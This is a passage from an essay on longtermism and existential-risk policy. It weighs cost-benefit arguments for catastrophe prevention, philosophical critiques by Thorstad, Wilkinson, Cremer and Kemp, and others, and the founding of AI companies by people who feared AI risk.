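Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 per cent over the century and 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times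 the chance of dying in a car crash. This estimate may be too high, because some of Ord's AI catastrophes could leave most people alive but permanently powerless.

To reduce the risk, they would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that checks wastewater for unfamiliar germs. They would also fund AI safety research and measures against nuclear war, such as keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years. The table shows their estimates of the benefit to Americans, both on cautious assumptions and on the ones they find more reasonable.

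| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | about $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | 1.6 | 20 |

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. On the cautious assumptions, their share alone is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

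The cut in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley defend the lower figure by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The higher figure is harder to defend. They would spend about $300 billion of the money on reducing pandemic risk, but on Ord's estimate engineered pandemics make up only about 0.3 points of the decade's risk. Unless the pandemic risk is higher than Ord's figure, as they believe, at least 0.2 points of the cut would have to come from the $20 billion they would spend on reducing the risks from AI and nuclear war.

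The conclusion can hold despite considerable doubt about this. To be worth its cost, the programme would have to cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points on the other cautious assumptions, or by 0.025 points on the more reasonable ones. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was a sixth of the specialists'. If the risk of these disasters were also a sixth of what Shulman and Thornley suppose, and the programme removed the same fraction of it, the benefit would fall to about $108 billion on the cautious assumptions, which is less than the programme's cost, and $1.3 trillion on the more reasonable ones, which is well above it.

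The case for pandemic defences can rest on past pandemics, without a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has struck about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost.

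### Where a longtermist government would go further

A government that gave full weight to future people would do even more to prevent extinction. If 100 trillion people could be born and each life is worth $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth $1 trillion. The same cut is worth about $3 million to Americans now alive.

Shulman and Thornley write that such a government might pay researchers large salaries to leave any field that carried even a tiny risk. It might also build self-sufficient underground colonies and permanently cut their residents off from the rest of the world. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.

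They call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it, because most citizens would withdraw their support. They also mention moral objections to imposing such sacrifices on people who reject the reasons for them, but their argument doesn't rely on these. The argument would therefore not apply if longtermists persuaded most voters.

They also claim, without giving a figure for the remaining risk, that the country would reduce existential risk almost as much by following cost-benefit analysis alone as by adopting a strong longtermist policy. One reason is that the best measures against extinction also save many present lives, so a government using cost-benefit analysis would already fund them. The other is that each safety measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of infecting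 more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance would, on its own, cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, as would early detection that halves the second. But if both are adopted, the later one removes only 0.25 points, because the other has already halved the risk.

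A strong longtermist might not find this reassuring. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, the last 0.25 percentage points are worth 250 billion of them. Although "almost as much" fairly describes the percentages, it understates what longtermists think they would lose.

Shulman and Thornley offer longtermists a compromise. Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, do little for people now alive, but many citizens might pay something for them on moral grounds. If Americans would each give $5 a year, the government could reasonably spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade citizens to pay more, but should commit not to push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise, voters may shut longtermists out of politics altogether, for fear that they would sacrifice the present if they gained power.

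### Danger within our own lifetimes

The blogger Scott Alexander argues for action from self-interest, without using a discount rate. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he cites a forecast of a 10 per cent chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive by 2031, and a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2052. If such AI could kill everyone, most people under 50 have a personal reason to worry, whether or not they think a stranger in the year 30,000 matters as much as they do.

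Alexander accepts that the two outlooks can disagree. He imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would take the chance of preventing the war. But the example depends on an invented way to help a billion people with certainty, and he thinks such choices rarely come up.

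People who reject or avoid longtermism often agree that existential risk is a serious danger. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022), rejects longtermism but thinks society prepares too little even for disasters that experts have predicted. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that reducing existential risk seems important without any grand philosophy. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that it matters even for people who see no value in creating happy people, because they still have to count the early deaths of everyone now alive.

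In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill agrees that the world should do far more even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he thinks the agreement between the two outlooks is fragile. If progress in AI slowed, people who had joined the cause out of fear for their own lives might leave it. Others might decide that AI could do so much for them personally that the risk was worth taking.

Self-interested people have reason to support spending on safety when the sacrifice is small, but they may oppose caution that delays something they badly want. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of curing ageing, and that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 5 per cent. A selfish 75-year-old would not want to wait, because the chance of dying in those ten years is about one in three, far more than the 5 points of risk that waiting removes. Someone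 who cared about later generations would wait.

### Wiser self-interest and longer lives

The journalist Robert Wright argues that humanity could do most of what it needs to do by pursuing its short-term interests wisely. His book *Nonzero* (2000) describes history as a series of situations in which people learned to benefit from cooperating. On this view, a leader who wants to avoid dying in a nuclear war already has enough reason to learn how a rival sees the world and to look for an agreement that helps both countries.

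Wright's advice would work well in a rivalry where each country prefers mutual caution and races only out of fear. Wisdom in that case means finding out that the rival feels the same. The advice would help much less where a country gains most by racing alone, because a perfectly wise but selfish leader would still break an agreement that nobody could enforce. It must therefore be combined with inspections and treaties, but it does not depend on longtermism.

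Some supporters of research on ageing hope that people who expected to live for centuries would want to protect those centuries out of self-interest. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, someone who would otherwise live, on average, another 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of dying in the catastrophe, compared with 50 per cent for someone who would otherwise live another 1,000.

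But longer lives would raise only *V*, the value people place on avoiding a catastrophe. Each person and each country would still receive only a small share of the benefit of preventing one. Ordinary impatience might also cancel much of the effect, since many 25-year-olds save little for a retirement they expect to reach. The treatments may come too late if the greatest danger falls in the next few decades. They could also create a new danger by letting dictators rule for longer, since death has ended many dictatorships.

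### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

Even if present interests are enough to justify a large programme, the far future might make it vastly more important. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He grants his opponents' ethical views, including that future people count fully, and questions only whether a high risk supports their conclusion.

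Suppose that each century of human life is worth *v*, that each carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and that a century counts only if humanity gets through it. Let *S* be the expected value of getting through the present one. It consists of this century's value plus a 1 − *r* chance of getting through the next century, which would again be worth *S*:

*S* = *v* + (1 − *r*) × *S*, so *S* = *v* / *r*

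A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*. Its value is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*

The gain does not depend on the size of the risk, *r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, getting through this century is worth five centuries, and halving the risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of doing so, for a gain of half a century. If *r* is 2 per cent, getting through is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk adds only 1 percentage point, so the gain is again half a century. When the risk is higher, the programme removes more danger but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. Halving a single year's risk gave the same kind of result in the earlier model of impatience.

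Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, far less than the astronomical values in many longtermist arguments. If later centuries grow steadily better, reducing the risk is worth more, but the gain is smaller when the risk is high. For example, if the *n*th century from now is worth *n* times the present one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20 per cent and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 per cent.

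The result changes if the danger is temporary, because surviving a few perilous centuries would then lead to a long, safe future. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20 per cent for a time and then falls.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
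| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and may as well enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Nobody has explained in detail how humanity would become wise enough to end it. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century, and an engineered disease could travel by spacecraft. Thorstad also criticises the 2020 model in which richer societies buy more safety, because it treats consumption as the source of danger when most of the feared risks come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's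 2024 model partly addresses this criticism by treating technology as a source of risk, though it still assumes that someone chooses the level of safety for everyone.

The best reply to Thorstad is that longtermists don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Even a 10 per cent chance of the case at the bottom left of the table is worth 16 centuries. To answer this, he would have to show that a short period of danger followed by near-perfect safety is extremely unlikely, which is much harder than showing that nobody has proved it will happen. He also leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the period of danger.

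His result does little to justify neglecting existential risks. Halving a 20 per cent risk of sudden extinction would save an expected 800 million of the eight billion people now alive, compared with 80 million for halving a 2 per cent risk. For the present generation, a higher risk is therefore still a stronger reason to act. Thorstad allows that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today, and that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable.

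### Would humanity recover from a smaller disaster?

Longtermists who follow Parfit usually assume that humanity would recover from a disaster that killed most people, and therefore that only extinction would affect the distant future. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question this assumption by asking how many children the survivors would have.

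One way to compare dangers is to divide the percentage of future lives a disaster would cost by the percentage of present lives it would cost. For extinction, the ratio is 100/100, or 1. If a war killed half of humanity and the population later recovered, the ratio would be close to 0. If governments already divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives, a donor who cares about all generations does best by funding work on the danger with the highest ratio.

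Whether the population recovers depends on what determines family size:

- If custom decides how many children people want, the survivors of a disaster that killed half of humanity would have families of the usual size. The population would stay at half of what it would have been, and the ratio would be 1.
- If land and other natural resources limit the population, as Thomas Malthus thought in 1798, survivors would have more resources each and could afford more children. The population would recover.
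- In a standard economic model, a shortage of workers raises wages, so time spent raising children costs parents more. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, disasters that kill more than about 13 per cent of people reduce the later population by an even larger percentage.

A war that destroyed half the factories and farmland along with half the people would leave each survivor about as rich as before. None of the three models predicts a recovery in that case, so preventing such a war could do as much for the long-term future, per dollar, as preventing extinction.

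Alexandrie and Eden also calculate the effect of saving lives with malaria nets. A net programme saves a life for about $5,000. Each survivor would also need about $40,000 of new capital, such as machines and buildings, for the economy to grow in proportion to the population. At $45,000 for each extra person, $100 would add about 0.0022 people to a world of eight billion. If the population stayed larger by that proportion for ever, and the expected number of future people were 10²⁴, the $100 would add about 275 billion lives. That is roughly 1,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for spending on protection against pandemics.

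Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this number literally, because it depends on people choosing family sizes in the same way indefinitely. If the population eventually reaches any fixed limit, such as the energy available on Earth, a few extra people today will not change its final size. Europe's population recovered within about two centuries of the Black Death, although Europe was then a poor farming society of the kind Malthus described. In a later summary, Alexandrie concludes more modestly that nothing guarantees a recovery.

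Alexandrie and Eden's assumption about governments is also hard to accept. Voters reward relief far more than preparedness, so governments have not spent money where it would save the most present lives. If they have spent almost nothing on a danger, the cheapest measures against it are still available, and a donor could do a great deal of good by funding them, whatever the ratio. Even if Alexandrie and Eden are right, a government would have reason to move some money from preventing extinction to preventing other large disasters, but not to spend less in total.

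### Can moral argument alone defeat longtermism?

Other critics say that longtermism relies on mistaken ethics, regardless of the numbers. They reject the idea that adding happy people makes the world better, or that we should simply maximise expected value. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, examines what such critics must accept to reject longtermism even if we had good ways to help a vast number of future people.

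In one thought experiment, a billion people are alive now and there are two possible policies. The first gives them great lives and leads to 100 billion later people with only fairly good lives. The second gives them fairly good lives and leads to 110 billion later people with great lives. Different people would be born later under each policy, because any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children.

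The second policy leads to more total wellbeing, a higher average and less inequality than the first. One could object that the first policy harms nobody, since the later people it produces have lives worth living and would never have existed under the second. But anyone who denies that the second policy's outcome is better must also deny that an outcome superior in all three ways is always better. Wilkinson suspects that drawbacks like this are greater than those of accepting longtermism.

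Critics could answer that he has left out what they care about, which is whether anyone has a complaint. Only the second policy gives anyone a complaint, and those people are alive now. This answer is consistent, but it uncomfortably implies that a generation could use up the Earth's resources for a small gain and its successors would have no complaint, so long as their lives were still worth living and its choices had changed which people were born.

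Wilkinson's argument also has limits that help the critics. He discusses which outcomes are better, not what people have a duty to do. He also accepts that longtermism may be false in practice if we have no promising ways to improve the distant future, and thinks critics would do better to argue from such facts, as Thorstad does.

### Where the failure lies

These disputes could change the estimated value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude, but they hardly affect the case based on the interests of people alive today. A person can agree with Thorstad about the future, or with the critics Wilkinson answers, and still conclude that the United States spends too little on prevention.

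Suppose a president counts only the benefit to Americans, discounted as in the first table, and the programme costs $400 billion. By the inequality used earlier to separate the causes of neglect, on the cautious assumptions the president would refuse if the office rewarded him or her for less than 62 per cent of the benefit, or if advisers thought the programme would cut the risk by less than 0.06 percentage points. On the more reasonable assumptions, a reward for 5 per cent of the benefit would be enough. A president who valued every American life at the usual rate could therefore still refuse because of poor incentives or doubts about the programme.

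Indifference to distant generations cannot explain why Congress spent so little on preventing pandemics after COVID-19, just as it cannot explain the shortage of masks in 2020. Nobody could still dismiss the danger as speculative. Yet, according to Shulman and Thornley, one law added only about $2 billion for prevention, and Congress dropped a further $2.7 billion from another bill.

People might still undervalue the living as well as the unborn. Officials base the value of a life largely on the extra pay that workers accept for slightly dangerous jobs. Scope neglect could also make people care less, per life, about a disaster that would kill billions than about a smaller one. If people do undervalue lives in these ways, urging them to care about future generations would not be the obvious remedy.

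Concern for others still matters, because almost everyone would benefit from a safer world but hardly anyone would gain enough personally to justify working for one. Suppose that a campaigner takes a job that pays $50,000 less than they could earn elsewhere, and their work cuts every American's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. The extra safety is worth $1 to the campaigner and $335 million to the country. A purely selfish person would turn the job down, but a generous person could take it even if they cared only about people alive today.

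## Could longtermism strengthen the habits it sets out to change?

Some critics think longtermism makes humanity less safe, even though longtermists want to protect it. They say it encourages faith in technology, deference to the rich and indifference to present suffering, all of which they count among the causes of the danger.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated research on existential risk since the field began. This approach combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists see value in our descendants becoming something beyond human, with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians think we should create as much wellbeing as possible, which can include creating more people. Few writers accept every part of the approach, so the label describes a general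 type, much as "capitalism" covers countries that differ from one another.

They mainly criticize Bostrom's definition of existential risk. He counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. If humans lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Many people wouldn't consider the first outcome a catastrophe at all, even though the definition doesn't imply that the two are equally bad.

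Ord tried to avoid this problem by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential and leaving open what that potential is. He proposes making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what that potential is. A transhumanist might think that a permanent ban on altering human biology would destroy it, while Hans Jonas might have thought the ban would protect it. The objection hardly applies to the study of extinction, because extinction would end almost any future people might value. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the question of which societies are worth having.

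They also call the techno-utopian view unrepresentative. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the wider group that includes utilitarians. In another, 90 per cent of the 760 transhumanists who responded were men. Neither figure measures what the public wants. Schubert and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, and it partly supports the longtermists, because most people found extinction uniquely bad after reading about a very good future. But that future contained happier people, not digital minds spread across the galaxy.

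### How could studying a danger increase it?

Climate researchers use the term "response risk" for the harm that can come from trying to reduce a danger. Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach carries a lot of response risk. If failing to develop advanced technology is itself a catastrophe, researchers can hardly recommend giving that technology up, even when they believe it causes most of the danger.

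Many of them recommend "differential technological development" instead, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years ahead which technologies will turn out to be protective and which dangerous, or that steering many technologies at once is easier than banning a few. They point to a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed such research. It followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty shows that governments can give up a military technology, but rainmaking had never decided a war, so they gave up much less than they would by renouncing advanced AI.

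Fear of extinction could also help leaders take more power. The United States let its president order a nuclear strike alone because of the threat of a sudden nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the disaster. This suggests that emergency powers may make disasters worse, but governments that handle disasters badly may also be the ones that want such powers.

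Their most worrying example is a 2019 paper by Bostrom about technologies that could destroy civilisation by default. He argued that the world might need constant surveillance to survive them, and imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. His proposal was conditional on such a technology being possible, but an aspiring dictator could easily ignore that condition. Some of the governments that would run the surveillance also build the most dangerous weapons.

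### Should citizens choose the risks?

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to judge policies on existential risk before governments adopt them, for example in assemblies that hear evidence and vote. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, recruit people with different values, and avoid remedies that could themselves go terribly wrong. They cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of more able but similar people, and they note that democracies avoid famines.

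Public opinion is less cautious than they suggest when they say that surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons. In a 2017 study, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran to Americans, and about 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Respondents might have changed their minds if they had discussed the question for several days. Still, elected governments in the United States, Britain and France all built nuclear arsenals.

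The case for assemblies is stronger when they are used to restrain extreme plans. It is hard to imagine a randomly chosen group of citizens agreeing to sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of settling the galaxy. But an assembly in one country cannot stop a rival country from building something dangerous.

### Does longtermism serve the rich?

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) that longtermism gives wealthy people a moral excuse to ignore present suffering. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, had said that climate change would be an existential risk only in a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Torres thinks the rich, who will suffer least from ordinary warming, welcome a theory that makes it a low priority.

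In the article, Torres blames calculations with very large numbers. In a 2021 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill calculated that if 100 trillion people are still to be born, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres finds it appalling to treat such a small reduction as equal to rescuing a million living people, and fears that political leaders could use such calculations to justify atrocities.

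Torres nevertheless agrees with longtermists that when a person is born makes no moral difference, and that we should make sacrifices for people in the distant future. They disagree about whether creating extra happy people is as good as saving people who already exist. Someone could therefore accept MacAskill's argument about the broken bottle and still reject the conclusion he and Greaves draw from the number of possible future lives.

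In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary objects more to what longtermists leave out. She says that Ord and MacAskill look for answers to climate change within the present economy, such as cleaner energy and agreements to cut emissions, and ignore the need for deeper social change. MacAskill does write that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but she dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he recommends achieving it by donating to effective charities. She thinks this approach attracts rich donors because it lets them see themselves as the world's saviours without asking how they became rich.

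Her best-known example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to a philanthropy he advised. Crary considers the suspected fraud a minor issue. Her larger complaint is that private foundations can shape public priorities without answering to voters, even when they obey the law.

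That complaint is hard to dismiss, but it applies to large charities in general. Longtermists also don't have to defend the present economy, as Venkatesh's longtermist argument against capitalism shows. And they haven't taken enough money to explain why the world does too little about climate change. Crary says effective altruist groups came to direct more than $400 million a year to all their causes, including poverty and animal welfare. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that philanthropists gave at least $7.5 billion to climate work in 2021. Longtermism might do more harm by influencing a few powerful people, but an interview with one of them is weak evidence of that.

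### Too abstract and too individual?

Critics also say that longtermists repeat two of the habits that cause the neglect, abstraction and individualism. Crary objects that they look at the world from "the point of view of the universe", where suffering is a quantity to add up. She thinks this hides injustice, because we can recognise injustice only if we know who harmed whom and how their societies came to allow it. A view that reduces people to numbers could also worsen the psychic numbing that Slovic describes.

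Longtermists use numbers partly to correct that numbness. There is also some evidence, though only from questionnaires, that they are not callous. Syropoulos and colleagues found that people with stronger longtermist beliefs were less likely to dehumanise outsiders. The critics have a stronger case if they argue that abstract arguments don't move people to act, since MacAskill's lecture changed viewers' beliefs slightly but did not make them work harder for charity.

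Critics call longtermism individualistic because longtermists advise people on donations and careers, although most existential risks come from governments and companies. But Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the usual case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A law, for instance, can impose the same safety standard on every laboratory, which no donor can do. This argument answers the criticism of longtermism as a theory, but not the complaint that its supporters have put too much effort into recruiting donors and talented graduates.

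### The agents of doom

Kemp, who also led *Climate Endgame*, blames the danger on a small number of powerful groups rather than on humanity's outlook. CSER's *Agents of doom*, a notice of an article he wrote for the BBC, quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and says the problem "is not about human nature".

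In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp supports this with a history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He argues that people are mostly egalitarian but that elites hungry for wealth and status make their societies fragile. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) lists ways this happens, including imperial overexpansion, environmental damage, competition within the elite and the impoverishment of everyone else. El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now* describes his remedies as democratic reforms, from limiting the power of the wealthy to regulating AI and nuclear weapons.

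Kemp's own paper with Cremer cites a finding that weakens the historical argument. The historian Walter Scheidel found that inequality within countries keeps rising until a war, revolution, plague or collapse reduces it. If so, most societies will be very unequal shortly before they collapse, even if inequality does not cause the collapse. Kemp would need to show that more equal societies of the same age and size lasted longer. The collapse of an ancient state is also very different from extinction, since most of its people could survive by farming elsewhere.

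His claim about the present is stronger for some risks than for others. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own nearly 90 per cent of them. A handful of companies build the most powerful AI. A 2017 report linked 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers, but most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel. Engineered pandemics fit his account less well if a small laboratory could create one.

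Even when only a few groups create a danger, many other people may allow it to continue. Kemp himself says that corporations and algorithms amplify "the worst of us", which suggests that what they amplify is already present in ordinary people. So although those groups may bear most of the blame, changing the public's outlook might still be one way to restrain them.

### How could we tell which diagnosis is right?

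Kemp's diagnosis and the diagnosis by orientations lead to different predictions. If concentrated power is the main problem, ordinary citizens should choose more caution when they have real control, and giving powerful people better values should change little. If outlook is the main problem, giving control to citizens who share that outlook should change little, but leaders who truly fear extinction should behave differently.

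France offers some evidence on Kemp's view that citizens would go further than those in power. In 2018 a planned rise in fuel tax set off the "yellow vest" protests, and the government dropped it. The government then asked 150 randomly chosen people how to reduce emissions fairly. They proposed 149 measures, many of them stricter than existing policy, and the government rejected or weakened a large number. The proposals support Kemp's view, but the protests count against it unless the protesters objected mainly to who would pay. Neither case concerns extinction, and nobody seems to have given citizens control over a technology that could cause it.

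We know more about what happens when people who fear extinction become powerful, because some of them founded AI companies.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he told Elon Musk, in an email later disclosed in a lawsuit, that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, so that the need to earn a return would not interfere with benefiting humanity.

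In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race to build human-level AI that would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building such AI first. But OpenAI needed far more money for computers than donors were offering, so in 2019 it created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

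Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that researchers needed access to the most powerful models to learn how to make them safe, and that a careful company at the frontier could influence the rest of the industry. Tallinn led the first round of investment, and Bankman-Fried's companies later put in $500 million. Anthropic says it kept its first Claude model for safety research in 2022 instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude four months later.

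Critics say that people who feared a race to build powerful AI added two competitors to it, and that ChatGPT's success pushed Google to move faster. Defenders reply that Google already had the money, the researchers and much of the technology to build powerful AI without them. They also credit Anthropic with a 2023 policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

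The two sides disagree about how a careful newcomer would affect the other companies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that existing companies would build powerful AI with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of getting there first and would run only a 10 per cent risk. If the others carry on as before, the newcomer reduces the total risk to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%, or 17.5 per cent. But if the extra competition makes the others cut corners and their risk rises to 24 per cent, the total becomes 20.5 per cent, slightly higher than it would have been without the newcomer. The founders had strong personal reasons to believe that they would reduce the risk.

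Events at OpenAI in November 2023 support Kemp's view that position matters more than belief. The non-profit's board still had legal control of the company and a duty to humanity rather than investors. It dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many stood to lose valuable shares if the company fell apart. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had not said that he posed any particular danger to the public, and many employees may simply have trusted him. But the board's legal power to put humanity first was of little use against investors and staff.

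The founding of these companies is good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't keep people out of a race, but weaker evidence that longtermism drew them in. As Scott Alexander pointed out, people can fear AI for their own sake, and Altman's email relied on distrust of Google and a belief that AI was inevitable. Cremer and Kemp criticise that belief, which they call technological determinism, but many people hold it without caring about the far future.

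The founders are also an unusual sample, because worried people who thought nobody should build such systems did not start companies to build them. The same fear has led others to try to stop or pause the work. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI training, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The companies' own pauses in 2026 suggest that people competing to build AI keep some freedom to act on their fears.

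### How much would longtermists sacrifice?

Moderate longtermism leaves room for duties to people alive today, and even strong longtermists can think it wrong to harm people for the sake of the future. But the critics' worry has some basis, because Greaves and MacAskill suggested in an early version of their paper that we could often begin by ignoring everything that happens in the next 100 or even 1,000 years.

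Greaves and Tarsney (2023) make the distinction more precise in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Minimal longtermism is the view that donors, policymakers and people choosing careers should direct much more effort to a few dangerous technologies, such as AI and engineered diseases. It could be true even if spending less than 2 per cent of the world's income on this work would be enough, and even if most decisions had nothing to do with the far future. Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that the far future should matter most in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if more than half of the world's income already went to improving it. Greaves and Tarsney find the arguments for the expansive version much more speculative.

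They also calculate how much the world should spend, assuming that doubling the spending on a cause halves the good done by the next dollar. If the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its income on reducing existential risk, and an extra dollar there does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, the best share is about 0.25 per cent. If the extra dollar instead does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is 71 per cent, leaving about $3,600 a year for each person to live on. Greaves and Tarsney say that reasonable people could defend either estimate.

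They doubt that a society could live like this, because it would lead to burnout, backlash and conflict. They also suggest that, once the world had paid for the most direct safety measures, the next best ones might be good government, education and prosperity, which help people now. If improving the far future did require extreme sacrifice, they would reject the rule that people must always do what is best overall. This reply protects people alive today, but it relies on practical limits and a separate theory of duty, because the calculation alone would allow the 71 per cent.

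### Would longtermists protect freedom?

Freedom is a better test than money, because the critics' worst fear is a government that uses survival to justify repression. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt 2023) argues that longtermists should be liberals. We don't know what people in later centuries will want, and they will probably know more than we do, so we should leave them able to choose for themselves and undo our mistakes.

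Protecting freedom now is usually the best way to protect it in the future, since both free and repressive institutions tend to last. Schmidt notes that promises of a brief dictatorship followed by a free society have turned out badly. Advanced AI could make the problem worse by helping a dictator keep power for a very long time. Longtermists therefore have their own reason to oppose Bostrom's surveillance system, which could make such a dictatorship possible.

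He accepts that some restrictions are justified, as when a government limits pollution to protect people who will live with its effects. The same reasoning would justify restricting an AI company whose products threatened everyone's future freedom. He also argues that most measures against catastrophe protect freedom in the near term, because disasters restrict it severely. The COVID-19 lockdowns are an example.

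But Schmidt describes the reasons for protecting present freedom as strong but not absolute. A leader who believed that extinction was close could claim that the threat justified an exception, and would be most likely to do so in an emergency, when few people could check the claim. Cremer and Kemp's warning about response risk therefore still applies despite his argument. The democratic control they demand also has a practical advantage over a philosopher's advice, because courts and parliaments can stop a leader even when the leader disagrees.

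Minimal longtermism does not resolve the complaint about who decides either, because it is aimed at philanthropists, talented individuals and policymakers, the same small groups that the critics think already have too much influence. A donor could accept Greaves and Tarsney's most modest figures and still fund a dangerous laboratory, sincerely believing that it would be safer than its rivals. Longtermists could reduce this risk without changing their ethics, for example by letting panels of ordinary citizens review their largest grants and by supporting laws that bind the companies they invest in.
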